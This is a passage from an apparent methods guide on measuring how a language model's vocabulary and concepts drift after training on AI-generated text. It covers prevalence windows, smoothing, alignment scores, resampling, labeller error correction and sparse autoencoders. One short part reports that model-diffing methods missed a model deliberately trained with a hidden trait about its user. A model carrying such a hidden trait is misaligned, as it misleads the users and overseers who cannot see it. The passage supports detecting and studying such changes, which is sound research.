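Language models can produce such texts too. Juzek and colleagues give the example of "EuroQol", a name from health research. If a model repeats it many times in response to two prompts, the name's rate in that model's output rises sharply, but its prevalence rises by only two texts.

Prevalence has a different weakness because it rises with text length. If each word in a text independently has probability r of being a given marker, the chance that a text of n words contains that marker is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. For a marker used once per 1,000 words, the chance is 11% in a 120-word text and 18% in a 200-word text. A model that only learned to write longer answers would therefore seem to have drifted toward every marker on the list.

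Prevalence also misses stylistic repetition. If a model goes from one dash in every paragraph to five, the share of paragraphs with a dash stays at 100%. Reporting the rate as well is useful, particularly for punctuation and grammatical patterns.

### Windows and smoothing

Juzek and colleagues solve the length problem by looking for each word only within a 50-word window of each text, counting punctuation marks as words. For each prompt, they draw a number between 0 and 1 and use it to place the window in the human text and every model's text. A 120-word text has 71 possible starting positions. If the number is 0.70, the window starts about 70% of the way through those positions and covers words 50 to 99. In a 200-word text, the same number gives words 106 to 155. The windows are therefore equally long and come from comparable places, which matters because phrases such as "in conclusion"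 cluster near the end. If any of the texts is too short for a window, they leave the prompt out of the comparison.

The window length is a compromise. Short windows leave much of the text unused, but common words appear in almost every long window, so their prevalence can't rise much further.

If c out of R windows contain a word, the obvious estimate of its prevalence is c/R. Juzek and colleagues instead use

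ℓ = (c + 0.5) / (R + 1),

which amounts to adding half a window with the word and half a window without it. This is Jeffreys smoothing. It keeps the estimate from being exactly 0 or 1, since a word that is missing from 1,000 windows could still turn up in the next one. A count of 20 in 1,000 goes from 2.00% to 2.05%, and a count of 0 goes from 0% to 0.05%.

Smoothing hardly affects a difference, but the ratio for a rare word depends on how much the researchers add to each count. Kobak and colleagues add 1, while Jeffreys smoothing adds a half. For a word in 30 of a model's windows and none of the human ones, Jeffreys smoothing gives a ratio of 61 and adding 1 gives 31. Researchers who report a ratio for a rare word should therefore also give the raw counts.

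### The Lexical Alignment Score

Juzek and colleagues introduced the Lexical Alignment Score in June 2026. For a single word w, it is the difference between two smoothed prevalences:

LAS(w) = ℓ_M(w) − ℓ_H(w),

where M is the model and H the human text. If a word appears in 18% of the model's windows and 10% of the human ones, its score is 0.08. A negative score means that the model uses the word less than people do. Averaged over the instruct models, the score was 0.162 for "these", 0.093 for "suggest", 0.077 for "furthermore" and 0.059 for "highlight". To measure drift, one can put the trained model in place of M and the starting model in place of H. (A companion measure, the Triangulated Preference Shift, estimates how much of the overuse arose after the base model.)

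To score a whole text, Juzek and colleagues look up the score Δ of each of its n words and take the root mean square:

total = √( (Δ₁² + Δ₂² + … + Δₙ²) / n ).

"Our work shows how" scores 0.014 and "Our work highlights how" scores 0.019. The second phrase scores higher because the model overuses "highlight" (Δ = 0.027). The model underuses "our" (Δ = −0.027), but squaring removes the sign, so "our" adds exactly as much to the total as "highlight" does.

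Squaring each word's difference from the human level prevents overuse and underuse from cancelling out, which is useful for measuring how unusual a model's vocabulary is. But squaring also removes the sign, so the total measures distance from human usage, not the direction of a change. Suppose a word's prevalence in a model's output is 2 percentage points below the human level before training and 2 points above it afterwards. Its prevalence has risen by 4 points, but its squared score is the same.

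A total of zero isn't a realistic target either, because human authors also write words that models overuse or underuse. Juzek and colleagues scored human text this way and got 0.0304, while the twelve models scored between 0.0304 and 0.0346 on the same abstracts. Almost all of a model's total is also present in human writing, so only the small excess over the human score is informative.

### An invented example

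The numbers in this example are invented. Each of four bodies of text supplies 1,000 windows, and the marker is "highlight".

| Body of text | Windows with the marker | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 20 | 2% |
| Starting model | 30 | 3% |
| Trained model | 70 | 7% |
| Source | 120 | 12% |

The drift is 7% − 3% = 4 percentage points, and the ratio is 7/3, or about 2.3. With s, t and q for the prevalence in the starting model, the trained model and the source, the share of the gap closed is

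(t − s) / (q − s) = (7 − 3) / (12 − 3) = 44%.

Smoothing changes these figures only slightly. None of the formulas include the human reference, because it was used only to establish that "highlight" is a marker.

The share of the gap closed puts common and rare markers on the same scale. At 0% the trained model has not moved, at 100% it uses the marker as often as the source does, and a negative value means it has moved away from the source. The share becomes unstable when the starting model is already close to the source. If the source used "highlight" in 35 windows instead of 120, the gap would be half a percentage point, and a chance difference of that size would look like complete convergence.

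Another 1,000 windows would give somewhat different numbers. If all the windows are independent, the standard error of the drift, which is the typical size of its chance error, is

√( 0.03 × 0.97 / 1,000 + 0.07 × 0.93 / 1,000 ) ≈ 0.0097,

or 0.97 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so the drift is 4 points plus or minus 1.9. For the share of the gap closed, the interval runs from about 23% to 66%, so the true share could be a quarter or nearly two thirds.

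Kaplan also reports the smallest change a study would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors, or 2.7 points here. Halving it would take four times as many windows.

### Which words each measure puts on top

Researchers often rank the whole vocabulary to see which words changed most, and the ranking depends heavily on the measure. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, show this with US Senate speeches about abortion from 1999 and 2000. When they ranked words by the difference in frequency between the parties, "to", "my" and "and" were among the most Democratic words, and "the", "of" and "not" among the most Republican. These words are so common that random variation alone produces large differences.

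Ranking by ratio had the opposite problem. It put obscure words such as "bankruptcy" and "Chinese" at the top, and the same problem explains the huge ratio that Paech and colleagues found for "Elara". "April" ranked as a more Republican word than "baby" because its Republican odds were 7.4 times its Democratic odds, compared with 5.4 times for "baby".

The usual fixes don't help much. Deleting function words such as "the" and "of" would also delete "her", which matters in a debate about abortion, and "these", which has the highest Lexical Alignment Score. Setting a minimum count removes the rarest words, but the words just above the minimum then take their place.

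Monroe and colleagues instead divide the log-odds ratio by its standard error. The odds of a word are its number of occurrences divided by the number of all other words. If the word occurs y_A times among the n_A words of text A, and y_B times among the n_B words of text B, then

δ = ln[ (y_A + α) / (n_A + α₀ − y_A − α) ] − ln[ (y_B + α) / (n_B + α₀ − y_B − α) ],

σ² ≈ 1/(y_A + α) + 1/(n_A + α₀ − y_A − α) + 1/(y_B + α) + 1/(n_B + α₀ − y_B − α),

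z = δ / σ.

Here α is an imaginary count of a word that the method adds to both texts, and α₀ is the sum of these counts over the whole vocabulary. Together they form a Dirichlet prior, which represents what one expects before seeing the data. If α is the same small number for every word, the effect is similar to Jeffreys smoothing. In an informative prior, α is proportional to how common the word is in general, so "the" gets a large imaginary count and "tapestry" a tiny one. Adding the same imaginary counts to both texts makes them more alike, so a word needs more evidence to stand out. With this prior, words such as "infant" and "brutal" replaced "the", "of" and "not" among the 20 most Republican words.

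The next table adds a very common word and a very rare one to the invented example, and applies the formulas to windows instead of individual words. The small prior adds half a window, as in Jeffreys smoothing. The informative prior adds 1,000 imaginary windows in which each word is as common as in human text, so 400 contain "these", 20 contain "highlight" and 1 contains "tapestry".

| Word | Windows, starting → trained model | Difference (points) | Ratio | z, small prior | z, informative prior |
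|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| these | 400 → 440 | 4.0 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| highlight | 30 → 70 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| tapestry | 0 → 3 | 0.3 | 7.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The words "these" and "highlight" are tied on difference. "Tapestry" has by far the highest ratio, but that ratio is based on only three windows. "Highlight" has clearly the highest z-score, and the only one above 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

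A z-score measures the strength of the evidence for a change, not the size of the change. With ten times as many windows and the same percentages, the drift of "highlight" would still be 4 points, but its z-score under the small prior would rise from 4.0 to 12.6. The z-score is therefore good for ranking words within one study but bad for comparing drift between studies, where the difference and the share of the gap closed are better.

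### Why to resample whole prompts

The formula for σ assumes that every occurrence is an independent draw, and this assumption failed badly for "Matilda". The interval of plus or minus 1.9 points assumes that windows are independent too. That assumption could fail if the 1,000 windows came from only 100 prompts, with ten answers to each. If a prompt invites the word "highlight", several of its ten answers may contain it, and those answers aren't independent evidence.

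With m answers per prompt and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.1, the interval widens from ±1.9 to ±2.6 points. If the ten answers always agreed, the interval would be ±6.0 points, and a drift of 4 points could easily be chance. On three tests with groups of related questions, Miller found that the correct standard errors were 1.1 to 3 times as large as those that ignored the grouping.

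Resampling whole prompts, a form of the statistical method called the bootstrap, avoids this mistake without requiring anyone to know the correlation:

1. Draw 100 prompts at random from the 100, allowing repeats.
2. For each prompt drawn, take all the windows from both models.
3. Compute the drift from these windows.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that covers the middle 95% of the results.

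Kaplan resamples 10,000 times and treats six paraphrases of a question as a single unit. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free software library that can resample this way.

Lijffijt and colleagues tested how much the choice of unit matters. They split 400 works of fiction at random into two groups of 200, compared the frequencies of 3,302 words, and repeated this 500 times. Because any differences between the groups were due to chance, a sound test should give a p-value below 0.05 in about 5% of the splits, below 0.10 in about 10%, and so on. The chi-square test failed this check for 57.6% of the words, including very common ones. Resampling whole texts failed it for only 3.6%, all of them infrequent and concentrated in few texts.

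Resampling by prompt also keeps the two models' answers to the same prompt together, so differences between prompts partly cancel out. Suppose each of the 1,000 windows in the example comes from a different prompt, and both models write "highlight" for 15 prompts, only the trained model does for 55, and only the starting model does for 15. The totals are still 70 and 30, but the interval narrows from ±1.9 to ±1.6 points.

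Collecting several answers per prompt reduces the noise further. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of 4% for a paired comparison of two models, and 1–2% after averaging over repeated answers. In one of Miller's examples, a second answer to each question cuts the variance by a third and four answers cut it by half. Even an unlimited number could not cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions and can only be reduced by adding questions.

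### Combining many markers into one score

A list can contain hundreds of markers, and one way to combine their counts is a weighted sum. *Output-Space Search* (2026) describes EQ-Bench's Slop-Score, a measure of stereotyped AI writing in which overused words make up 60% of the score, "not X, but Y" constructions 25%, and three-word phrases 15%. One could measure drift by comparing the score before and after training, but the result would depend on the weights. For example, a model that picked up only the "not X, but Y" construction would score quite differently under another set of weights.

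Scales with a ceiling cause a different problem, because they hide differences above the ceiling. *SlopBench* (2026) scores 16 classes of markers, such as "delve" and the em dash. A class gets 0 if the model is at or below the human rate, and 100 if it is at least three times that rate. Almost all the median scores fell at fixed points of the scale, and six classes were at 0 in every kind of text where they had a score. This scale would be a poor measure of drift. In the invented example, the trained model uses "highlight" 3.5 times as often as people do, and the source uses it 6 times as often. Both would score 100, as if the trained model had fully caught up with the source.

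*An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* counts the abstracts that contain at least one word from a set of marker words. The resulting share is easy to understand, but it can't exceed 100%. Suppose that each marker appears in 3% of windows before training and 7% after, independently of the others. With 20 markers, the share of windows that contain at least one rises from 46% to 77%. With 100 markers, it rises only from 95% to almost 100%, even though each marker has become more than twice as common.

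The share of the gap closed avoids the ceiling and keeps the direction. Over a whole list of markers, it becomes

share = Σ (t − s)(q − s) / Σ (q − s)².

A word raises the share when it moves toward the source and lowers it when it moves away. A word that is less common in the source therefore raises the share when its frequency falls. Suppose the list contains "highlight", with the numbers above, and "look", which falls from 10% to 8% while the source is at 4%. The share is (4 × 9 + 2 × 6) / (9² + 6²) = 41%. If both words had moved equally far in the opposite direction, the share would be −41%, but a root mean square of the changes would be the same in both cases.

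The formula gives the most weight to words with the widest gaps. It also has a small upward bias, because s appears in both factors of the numerator. If the starting model's sample contains too few uses of a word by chance, both the movement and the gap look too large. The bias hardly matters for markers with wide gaps, but it can matter across thousands of words with almost no gap. Computing t − s and q − s from separate samples of the starting model removes the bias from the numerator.

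A method by Liang and colleagues estimates a similar quantity from the whole vocabulary. It treats a body of text as a mixture (1 − α)P + αQ, where P describes the word frequencies of human text and Q those of AI-generated text, and finds the α that makes the observed sentences most probable. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) explains the method and uses it to detect AI-generated text in research papers and peer reviews. To measure drift, one could take P from the starting model and Q from the source. For "highlight" alone, 7 = (1 − α) × 3 + α × 12 gives an α of 44%, the same as the share of the gap closed. Using a single α means assuming that all words move by the same proportion, but a trained model may adopt some of the source's words fully and others not at all.

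A single score can hide a change that affects only a few items. In a preliminary run, Kaplan's overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change, although two of them had clearly shifted. Similarly, a large rise in a few phrases could barely affect an average over hundreds of markers, so the report should include results for individual markers as well as the overall score.

### Testing thousands of words

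If someone tests 5,000 unchanged words, each at the 5% level, about 250 will appear to have changed. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) tested which words were more common in articles that language models rated highly, and describes false positives as "almost certain to occur" in such a search.

The Bonferroni correction, the strictest common remedy, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 5,000 words, a p-value must be below 0.00001, which corresponds to a z-score of about 4.4, so even "highlight", with a z-score of 4.0, would not count as significant.

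The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × k/m, where k is its position in the order. It then accepts every word up to that point. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted words should be false finds. The p-value of "highlight" is about 0.00007, so the word would pass if, for example, seven other words had smaller p-values. The study of research topics used this procedure and notes that it still makes missed words more likely.

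Neither correction can fix p-values that were wrong to begin with, such as those from a chi-square test that ignores which text each word came from. Both must cover every comparison the researchers made, including those they don't report. Testing one combined score for a list finalized before training avoids most of the problem, because it is a single test.

Choosing words and measuring them on the same texts exaggerates their drift, and a correction for multiple tests doesn't undo this either. Kaplan chose to study self-interest because a preliminary run had shown a large drop there, about 18 percentage points. With newly written questions, the drop was 12 points. Words found by searching the whole vocabulary also need to be measured again on new prompts before anyone reports how far they have moved.

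## How can concepts be counted when the wording varies?

A model can adopt an idea from its training text without adopting its wording. Suppose the agents on Moltbook often write about the "emergence" of a self, and a model trained on their posts writes that "something woke up that nobody had programmed". A count of "emergence" would miss this drift. It would also include unrelated uses of the word, such as a sentence about the emergence of the railways.

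Models seem to differ in more than their words. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) trained classifiers to recognise which model had written a response. The classifiers were about as accurate when another model first paraphrased the responses or translated them into Chinese. When the other model instead summarised each response in one paragraph, accuracy fell sharply but stayed well above chance.

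Words can also change while the idea stays the same. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) found that people mostly write "important" where language models also use "crucial", "significant" and "authoritative". A model that switches from "important" to "crucial" has changed its wording, but not how often it describes things as important.

### Groups of related words

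The simplest method is to count a group of words with similar meanings as one item. Suppose "important" appears in 10% of the starting model's windows and "crucial" in 2%, and after training each appears in 6%. If the two words never share a window, the group stays at 12%, so the concept is as common as before even though "crucial" has tripled.

In the podcasts that Anderson and colleagues studied, the use of synonyms for AI-associated words barely changed, so speakers had not replaced those synonyms wholesale. A small replacement would be hard to detect, though. The synonyms for "delve" were "explore", "investigate", "examine", "research" and "probe". "Delve" rose by only 1.4 uses per million words, and a fall of that size would be indistinguishable from the normal variation in the use of a word as common as "research".

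Researchers can also use ready-made groups of words. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) uses LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a program whose dictionary sorts words into psychological and linguistic categories. Its religion category includes "God", "hell" and "church", and its achievement category includes "work", "beat" and "overcome". A plain count of these words would treat "what the hell" as religion and "beat the eggs" as achievement. Labelling parts of speech solves only some of these cases, because "beat" is a verb in both "beat the eggs" and "beat the record".

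Software can propose words for a group by using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that similar meanings get similar numbers. Someone still needs to check the proposals. For example, Juzek found that "emphasize" was less similar to *beklemtonen*, its direct Dutch translation (0.47), than to *afwerken*, which means "to finish" (0.65).

Word groups work best for concepts with a small, stable vocabulary. No list could cover all the ways an agent might write that it doubts it has a self.

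### Topic models

A topic model groups words automatically, based on which ones tend to occur in the same texts. It represents each topic as a set of word probabilities and each text as a mixture of topics (*Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models*, 2026). For example, a forum post might be 70% a topic whose most probable words are "memory", "context" and "session", and 30% a topic whose most probable words are "token", "wallet" and "price".

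BERTopic, a newer tool, computes an embedding for each text, groups texts with similar embeddings, and labels each group with its most distinctive words. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) used it to check whether papers on language technology from before and after chatbots covered comparable subjects. They largely did, since in 39 of the 70 topics neither period supplied more than 60% of the papers, after adjusting for the number of papers from each period.

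One could measure drift by fitting a single topic model to the pooled texts from the source, the starting model and the trained model, then comparing how common each topic is in the three sets of texts. Fitting a separate topic model to each set would produce topics that don't match across the sets.

Topic modelling suits free writing better than answers to fixed prompts. If both models answer the same question about gardening, a topic model will probably assign both answers to a gardening topic, even if one of them has begun to mention emergence. The results also depend on how many topics the researcher chooses. Because a topic model may find the same wrong topics on every run, *Repeatability is not recovery* (2025) also tests topic models on simulated texts whose true topics are known.

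Someone also has to work out what each topic means. *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help* (2025) contrasts traditional topic models, which return keywords, with newer ones built on language models, which return descriptions such as "Trade: focuses on the exchange of goods".

### Asking a language model to label each text

If researchers already know which concepts matter, they can give a language model a text and a definition of each concept, and use it to label whether the text contains that concept. Unlike a word list, this method can count "something woke up that nobody had programmed" as emergence and exclude a passage about the emergence of the railways.

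*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) did this on a large scale with fiction. The researchers derived 10,272 writing prompts from short stories by human authors and had five models each write a story for every prompt. They set aside 600 stories for GPT-5.1, which compared stories written to the same prompt and proposed questions whose answers differed between the human and AI stories. One question asks how often the narrative jumps across time, on a scale from 1 to 5. Removing near-duplicates left 304 questions, which Gemini 3 Flash answered for all 61,608 stories.

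A classifier given only the 257 answers unrelated to style could tell human from AI stories with a macro-F1 of 93.2% (macro-F1 gives the two kinds of story equal weight). On AI stories edited to change their style, it scored 93.9%. The AI stories explained their themes too much and tended to have tidy plots with a single thread. This compares models with people, but one could ask the same questions about stories from a starting model and a trained model.

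The labels were fairly reliable. On 240 answers, agreement between Gemini 3 Flash and human readers was 0.84, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. One weakness is that Gemini was also one of the five models whose stories it labelled.

A labeller's accuracy is limited by the definition it is given. If the definition of emergence doesn't mention ant colonies, the model will classify them in its own way, possibly the same way every time. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) points out that a more accurate model doesn't remove this kind of bias. According to *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), different language models also make different errors, so a finding can depend on which one the researcher chose. Running a second labeller from another company is a cheap way to check for this.

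### Sparse autoencoders

All these methods except topic models require someone to choose the concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder doesn't. When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, x, and single numbers in the list rarely mean anything by themselves. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts x into a longer list, a, and then back into an approximation of x:

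a = σ(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂a + b₂,

where σ is a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights W and b so that x̂ is as close to x as possible while nearly all entries of a are zero. Because only a few entries can be active at once, many of them come to correspond to something recognisable, such as mentions of dogs. These entries are the features.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use features to compare two sets of texts. Their method, which first appeared in December 2025, has six steps:

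1. Feed every text from both sets into one "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and record which of 65,536 features are active on each token. The reader can be a different model from the ones that wrote the texts.
2. Count a feature as present in a text if it is active on at least one token.
3. Compute the share of texts in each set that contain the feature, and subtract one share from the other.
4. Take the 200 features with the largest gaps. For each one, show a language model ten texts in which the feature is active and ten in which it isn't, and have it describe the difference.
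5. Have a language model condense these descriptions into at most ten hypotheses, for example that one set of responses asks for more context.
6. Have a language model check every response for each hypothesis, and compute the difference again from its answers.

The third step is the same difference in prevalence as for a marker word, so the texts should again be equally long.

The study also came close to measuring drift. Jiang and colleagues examined a sample of 10,000 prompts and responses from the data used to fine-tune a model called Tulu 3. They noticed that features for mathematics and lists in the prompts tended to occur with features for "hope" in the responses. Many of the mathematics answers contained the phrase "I hope it is correct", because the model that generated them had instructions to include it. Tulu 3 learned the phrase and also used it on some coding problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct,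 which comes from the same base model, never did.

The researchers tested the method on known differences, using film descriptions sorted by genre and chatbot responses that GPT-4o had rewritten in 13 tones. GPT-5 judged how well the five features with the largest gaps matched the true difference, giving 1 for a match, 0.5 for something related and 0 for a miss. A feature for slang and informal speech scored 1 for the "casual" tone, while a feature for groups gathering to tell stories scored 0 for the "imaginative" tone. The average score was 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones.

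A simple baseline, in which GPT-5 read both sets and described the main difference in a sentence, scored 0.90 and 0.78 with that one description, while the autoencoder had five features to match. In the study's comparisons of real models, methods that relied only on language models used 2 to 8 times as many tokens as the autoencoder. The autoencoder's hypotheses also covered more of what was distinctive when the researchers compared one model with many others. With only two models, as in a measurement of drift, its coverage was similar or slightly worse.

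*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, February 2026) compared the approach with a more careful baseline. In this baseline, a language model lists the differences between two models' responses to the same prompt, software groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group. Both methods produced hypotheses from 1,000 prompts, which a language model then tested on 500 new prompts. The two methods predicted about equally well which model would show a behaviour.

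The baseline and the autoencoder method described model changes in different terms. In a comparison of two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the baseline reported that one used tables to organise information, while the autoencoder method reported more pipe and hyphen characters, the symbols that make up a table. A direct count confirmed the increase in tables, from 0.7% to 13.9% of responses. For a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, only the baseline detected that responses had become shorter, falling from an average of 496 tokens to 68.

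Both methods missed the hidden trait of a third model, which its makers had trained to assume that the user is a woman. Few of the 1,000 prompts were likely to reveal this assumption. If neither method finds a difference, the model may still have changed in ways that the prompts didn't bring out. Someone who suspects that a model has absorbed the agents' ideas about the self should therefore include some prompts where those ideas could come up.

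For a single comparison between a starting model and a trained one, the baseline is probably the better first choice, because its descriptions are closer to what people mean by a concept. A sparse autoencoder is useful for many comparisons, or for small habits of formatting and phrasing, but its results can also change with form. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that changing the context or format around a prompt altered the set of active features more than small edits to the text did.

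A related tool, the crosscoder, compares the internal activity of two models instead of their output. It learns one set of features for both models and shows which belong to only one. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserved some features for each model in advance. On artificial data with known differences, this version found more of the concepts that only one model had, but usually raised more false alarms. A crosscoder could in principle detect a change that the prompts fail to bring out. But it requires access to the internals of both models, and it doesn't show how often a model writes about a concept.

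### Correcting for labelling errors

Every labeller makes mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of texts with the concept that it catches, and its specificity is the share of texts without the concept that it correctly leaves out. The formula that Visokay and colleagues applied to the flagged share of web pages corrects the observed prevalence for both kinds of error. Written in terms of specificity, it is

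true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers.

Suppose a labeller with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 finds a concept in 8% of the starting model's texts and 12% of the trained model's. The true prevalence is (0.08 − 0.05) / 0.85, or about 3.5%, before training and (0.12 − 0.05) / 0.85, or about 8.2%, after it. The true prevalence more than doubles, while the labelled prevalence rises only by half.

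The raw labels overstate how common the concept is and understate how much it has changed. Most texts don't contain the concept, so there are many false alarms. With these error rates, the labels overstate the frequency of any concept present in fewer than a third of texts. The constant specificity − 1 at the top of the formula cancels out when one model's rate is subtracted from the other's, so the observed difference is the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) derives this result for a classifier used in drug discovery. Here the factor is 0.85, so an observed rise of 4 points corresponds to a true rise of 4.7 points.

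The formula can give an impossible estimate when the labeller finds very little. If it had found the concept in 4% of texts, fewer than its false alarms alone should produce, the corrected prevalence would be −1.2%. A result of zero from a labeller with low sensitivity is also almost no help in estimating prevalence. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that caught only about a fifth of the faults in an automated agent's conversations and, on one set, reported none.

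Estimates of sensitivity and specificity come from texts that people have labelled by hand, and they add uncertainty of their own. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected prevalence θ as

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + θ² × se(1 − se)/m₁ ] / (se + sp − 1)²,

where p is the observed prevalence in n texts, se and sp are the sensitivity and specificity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of hand-labelled texts without and with the concept. With 1,000 texts from the trained model and 200 hand-labelled texts of each kind, the 95% interval around 8.2% is plus or minus 4.1 points. If the error rates were known exactly, it would be plus or minus 2.4. Nearly all the extra uncertainty comes from the specificity, so for a rare concept it is best to hand-label mostly texts that don't contain it.

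### When the errors depend on style

The calculation above assumes that the labeller makes the same errors on both models' texts. But training on AI-generated text changes a model's style, and style can affect the labeller's accuracy. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that even a labeller with 95% accuracy can bias a result if its errors are related to what the researcher is comparing.

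In *Evaluating Bias in Chinese Large Language Models across Tasks and Registers*, Zhou (2026) had five language models label 300 Chinese statements for toxicity, discrimination or suspected misinformation. The models mislabelled 10.9% of the statements in formal language and 23.5% of the ironic versions of the same statements. People also agreed less about the ironic versions, so part of the increase may come from unclear cases. In a test with four models, instructions to watch for irony lowered the error rate by 9.6 percentage points.

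Formatting can also affect judgments of quality, at least when language models make them. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used 30 pairs of responses with the same content, one formatted and one in plain prose. Four of five models preferred the formatted response in 73% to 97% of pairs, compared with 57% for two human readers.

A small effect of this kind could produce the whole result in the example. Suppose the trained model has picked up a solemn, abstract style, which the labeller more often mistakes for talk of emergence. The labeller's specificity is still 0.95 on the starting model's texts but only 0.91 on the trained model's. The true prevalence after training is then (0.12 − 0.09) / 0.81, or 3.7%, almost unchanged from 3.5% before. If the correction used a specificity of 0.95 for both models, the concept would appear to have more than doubled.

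Hand-labelled samples from both models can show whether the labelling model's error rates differ between them. The researcher draws texts at random from each model, mixes them, and has people label them without knowing which model wrote each text or how the labelling model classified it. Comparing the two sets of labels gives a separate sensitivity and specificity for each model's texts. A sample from only one model would not reveal a difference. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had to assume that error rates measured on comparisons involving AI-written reviews also held for comparisons between human reviewers, and it describes this assumption as untested. The samples should be random because error rates from conveniently chosen texts can make the correction wrong, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains.

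For each model, the researcher needs about 630 texts that don't contain the concept to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a specificity of 0.95 and one of 0.91.

A test that takes less work is to rewrite some of the starting model's texts in the trained model's style, have a person confirm that the ideas are the same, and check whether the labels change. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) uses this design to test language models that evaluate scientific ideas, keeping each idea fixed while varying its presentation.

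Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that correcting two models' results with the same error rates can make a comparison between them less accurate. The study concerns correct answers rather than concepts, but the formula is the same. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the language model that graded the answers was much worse at judging Gemma's. The uncorrected grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting them with shared error rates put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. When each model's grades were corrected with its own error rates, the interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points, too wide to show which model was more accurate.

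If the error rates differ, the hand labels may be the best evidence. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) notes that they give an unbiased but noisy estimate on their own. In the example with true rates of 3.5% and 8.2%, hand-labelling 1,000 random texts from each model would measure the drift to within 2.1 points. Using the same hand labels to correct a language model's labels would measure it to within about 2.3 points, even if that model labelled an unlimited number of texts.

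A method called PPI++ combines the two more efficiently. It starts from the prevalence among the hand-labelled texts and adjusts it by

λ × (labeller's rate on all texts − labeller's rate on the hand-labelled texts),

where λ is close to zero if the labeller is poor. In the example, this would narrow the interval to about plus or minus 1.5 points. In Fiedler's biology test, it was the only method that put Gemma ahead, but it overstated the lead at 14.9 points.

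## How can one tell that a model has moved toward one particular source?

In May 2025, DeepSeek released R1-0528, an update of its reasoning model R1. Sam Paech, who maintains the EQ-Bench tests of AI writing, compared the words that R1-0528 overused in stories with those that other models overused. Its overused words resembled those of Google's models more than the earlier version's had. Breunig (2025) reports in *Using 'Slop Forensics' to Determine Model Ancestry* that Paech inferred DeepSeek had probably switched from OpenAI's models to Google's Gemini to generate synthetic training data.

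To show that a model has moved toward one particular source (source-specific drift), one has to measure its distance to several possible sources. The result depends on which sources are included in the comparison.

### Word profiles and family trees

Paech describes the procedure in *Slop Forensics Toolkit*. Each model first writes stories, about a hundred in the toolkit's example. The software counts words, word pairs and word triples, leaves out common words such as "the", and lists the items each model uses most. It then turns each list into a row of ones and zeros, where a 1 means an item is on that model's list.

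These rows go into PHYLIP, a program that biologists use to reconstruct how species are related. It treats each model as a species and each word as a trait that a species can gain or lose, and looks for the tree that needs the fewest changes. Suppose that "tapestry" and "testament" are on the lists of models P and Q but not on those of R and S. A tree that pairs P with Q needs one change per word, or two in total, while a tree that pairs P with R and Q with S needs four, so the program chooses the first.

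A model's word profile gives some evidence of where the model comes from. In the Antislop study, Paech and colleagues built each profile from the items with the highest ratio of model to human frequency. They found that profiles were similar within a model family and differed between families.

The tree is a cruder summary than the profiles. It gives every word on a model's list equal weight, even one that barely qualifies, and ignores words that just miss the list. The program also draws a tree whether or not the data fit one, and a tree gives each model a single place. That suits species, which inherit from one line of ancestors, but a developer can train a model on text from several other models at once.

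### Why similarity does not prove the source

Two models can use the same words unusually often even if neither trained on the other's text. Breunig notes that models from different companies are converging on habits such as using the name "Elara". If two companies buy the same dataset, or generate training data with the same third model, their models will come to sound alike.

A model can also come to resemble another by training on AI-generated text from the web. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), DeepSeek's researchers told referees that the original R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that its base model had trained on web pages, including any AI-generated text on them. R1 could therefore resemble OpenAI's models even if DeepSeek never queried them.

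Similarity also has no direction. The overlap between two word lists would be the same if Google had trained Gemini on DeepSeek's output.

Paech compares two versions of R1, which is better than examining only one, because habits that both versions share cannot explain a change between them. But DeepSeek may have changed many things between the versions, including the preference training. The word profiles make it reasonable to suspect that Gemini was the source. We can learn how often such suspicions are right only from models whose teacher is known.

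### From words to parts of speech

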